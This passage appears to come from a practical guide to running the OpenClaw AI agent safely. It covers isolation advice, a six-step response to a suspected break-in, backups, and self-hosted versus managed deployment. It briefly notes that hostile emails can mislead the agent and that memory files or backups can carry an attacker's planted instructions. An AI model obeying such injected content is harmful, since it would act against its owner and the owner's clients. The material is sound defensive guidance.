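Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) recommends a dedicated virtual machine or separate computer, accounts created only for the agent, regular checks of its memory, and a plan for rebuilding the machine. It adds that in most environments it may be right not to use OpenClaw. Microsoft wrote this mainly for companies, in February, before many of OpenClaw's security fixes.

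IMDA is more open to people experimenting within clear limits. It tells individuals to keep OpenClaw away from financial transactions and sensitive personal data. It also warns that basic containers or virtual machines may not isolate the agent well enough without other controls, such as limits on outgoing connections.

Zheng and colleagues cite warnings from other governments: an alert about OpenClaw from China's national computer emergency team, and joint guidance on AI agents from six authorities, including the US National Security Agency and Australia's cyber security centre.

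The example follows most of this advice but breaks one rule. Microsoft says the agent should have access only to non-sensitive data, and client email is often confidential. The owner could follow the rule by giving the agent only newsletters and booking confirmations, but would then have to read client email without its help.

### What to do after a suspected break-in

Suppose the owner finds an unfamiliar device in the gateway's list of paired devices. The safest response is to assume that the intruder has copied every secret on the server, then work in this order:

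1. **Isolate the server.** Use the hosting company's website to block traffic in both directions, and disconnect any paired nodes. Leave the server switched on, because a restart can erase OpenClaw's logs.
2. **Revoke credentials from a clean device.** The owner's usual laptop may be where the theft began. Start with the email and hosting accounts, which an intruder could use to regain access to others, then replace the model key, bot token, code-hosting key and calendar login.
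3. **End open sessions.** A new password doesn't always log out someone who is already signed in. At each service, sign out all devices, remove unfamiliar apps and look for new email-forwarding rules.
4. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs through the hosting company's console, then take a snapshot of the disk. Keep both private, since they contain client email and old keys.
5. **Rebuild.** Create a new server from a clean image, install the current version of OpenClaw and generate new tokens.
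6. **Restore only what the owner has inspected.** Read each memory file and skill before copying it over, and recreate scheduled jobs by hand.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* also says to contain the intruder and replace credentials before studying the logs, because a thief can keep using stolen keys while the owner reads. The owner should replace even the protected entries in OpenClaw's secret store, because ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that they aren't encrypted on disk.

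By default, OpenClaw writes its logs to the server's temporary folder. IMDA recommends moving them to a permanent one before anything goes wrong. OpenClaw's instructions still direct owners to transcripts in text files, although version 2.0 keeps them in a database, so the owner should save both the files and the database. An intruder who controlled the server could have edited these records, so it is important to check them against the login histories at the email and code-hosting services.

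OpenClaw's procedure ends with another audit and a report of what happened, but doesn't tell the owner to rebuild. Microsoft and IMDA both recommend rebuilding, which is safer because the audit might miss a scheduled job that lets the intruder back in.

Backups need care for the same reason. Microsoft explains that copying only OpenClaw's workspace folder saves the agent's working files without its credentials. That copy can still contain an attacker's instructions, though. OpenClaw's October release added full backups, but the owner shouldn't restore one made after the break-in.

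The owner also has to check what the agent changed elsewhere. Rebuilding the server won't remove a malicious line from a client's website, so the developer should review every code change made since the system was last known to be safe. The developer should also tell any clients whose email the intruder may have read.

### Self-hosting compared with a managed service

A managed service runs the agent on a company's computers and looks after the software. The customer has less to maintain but has to trust that company with more.

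| Question | Self-hosted on a rented server | Managed service |
|---|---|---|
| Who can access stored messages and keys? | The owner and potentially the hosting company | The service company |
| Who reads the text sent to the model? | The model provider and any router | The model provider and the service company |
| Who installs security fixes? | The owner | The service company |
| Who decides which tools and add-ons the agent can use? | The owner | The company, with some choices for the customer |
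| Who has the logs after a break-in? | The owner | The company, which decides what to share |
| Whom could one break-in affect? | The owner and the owner's contacts | Potentially many customers |

A managed service is probably safer for someone who won't install updates or read an audit report. The provider can fix a flaw for every customer at once, while thousands of self-hosted gateways may stay vulnerable for months. But a hostile email can mislead either kind of agent, so the customer still needs to limit the agent's account access and control what it sends.

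Cloudflare's Moltworker is one arrangement between the two. It runs OpenClaw in a small virtual machine that disappears when a task ends, and it requires a login for the administration page, according to VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access*. Discarding the machine removes malware that exists only there, but the agent's saved files survive in encrypted storage, so a false memory could return with the next task.

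*ASTELD* compared eight agent platforms and found none that both ran on the user's own machine and provided the level of security large companies expect. For now, an owner who wants both has to build the protections separately, as the developer in this example did.
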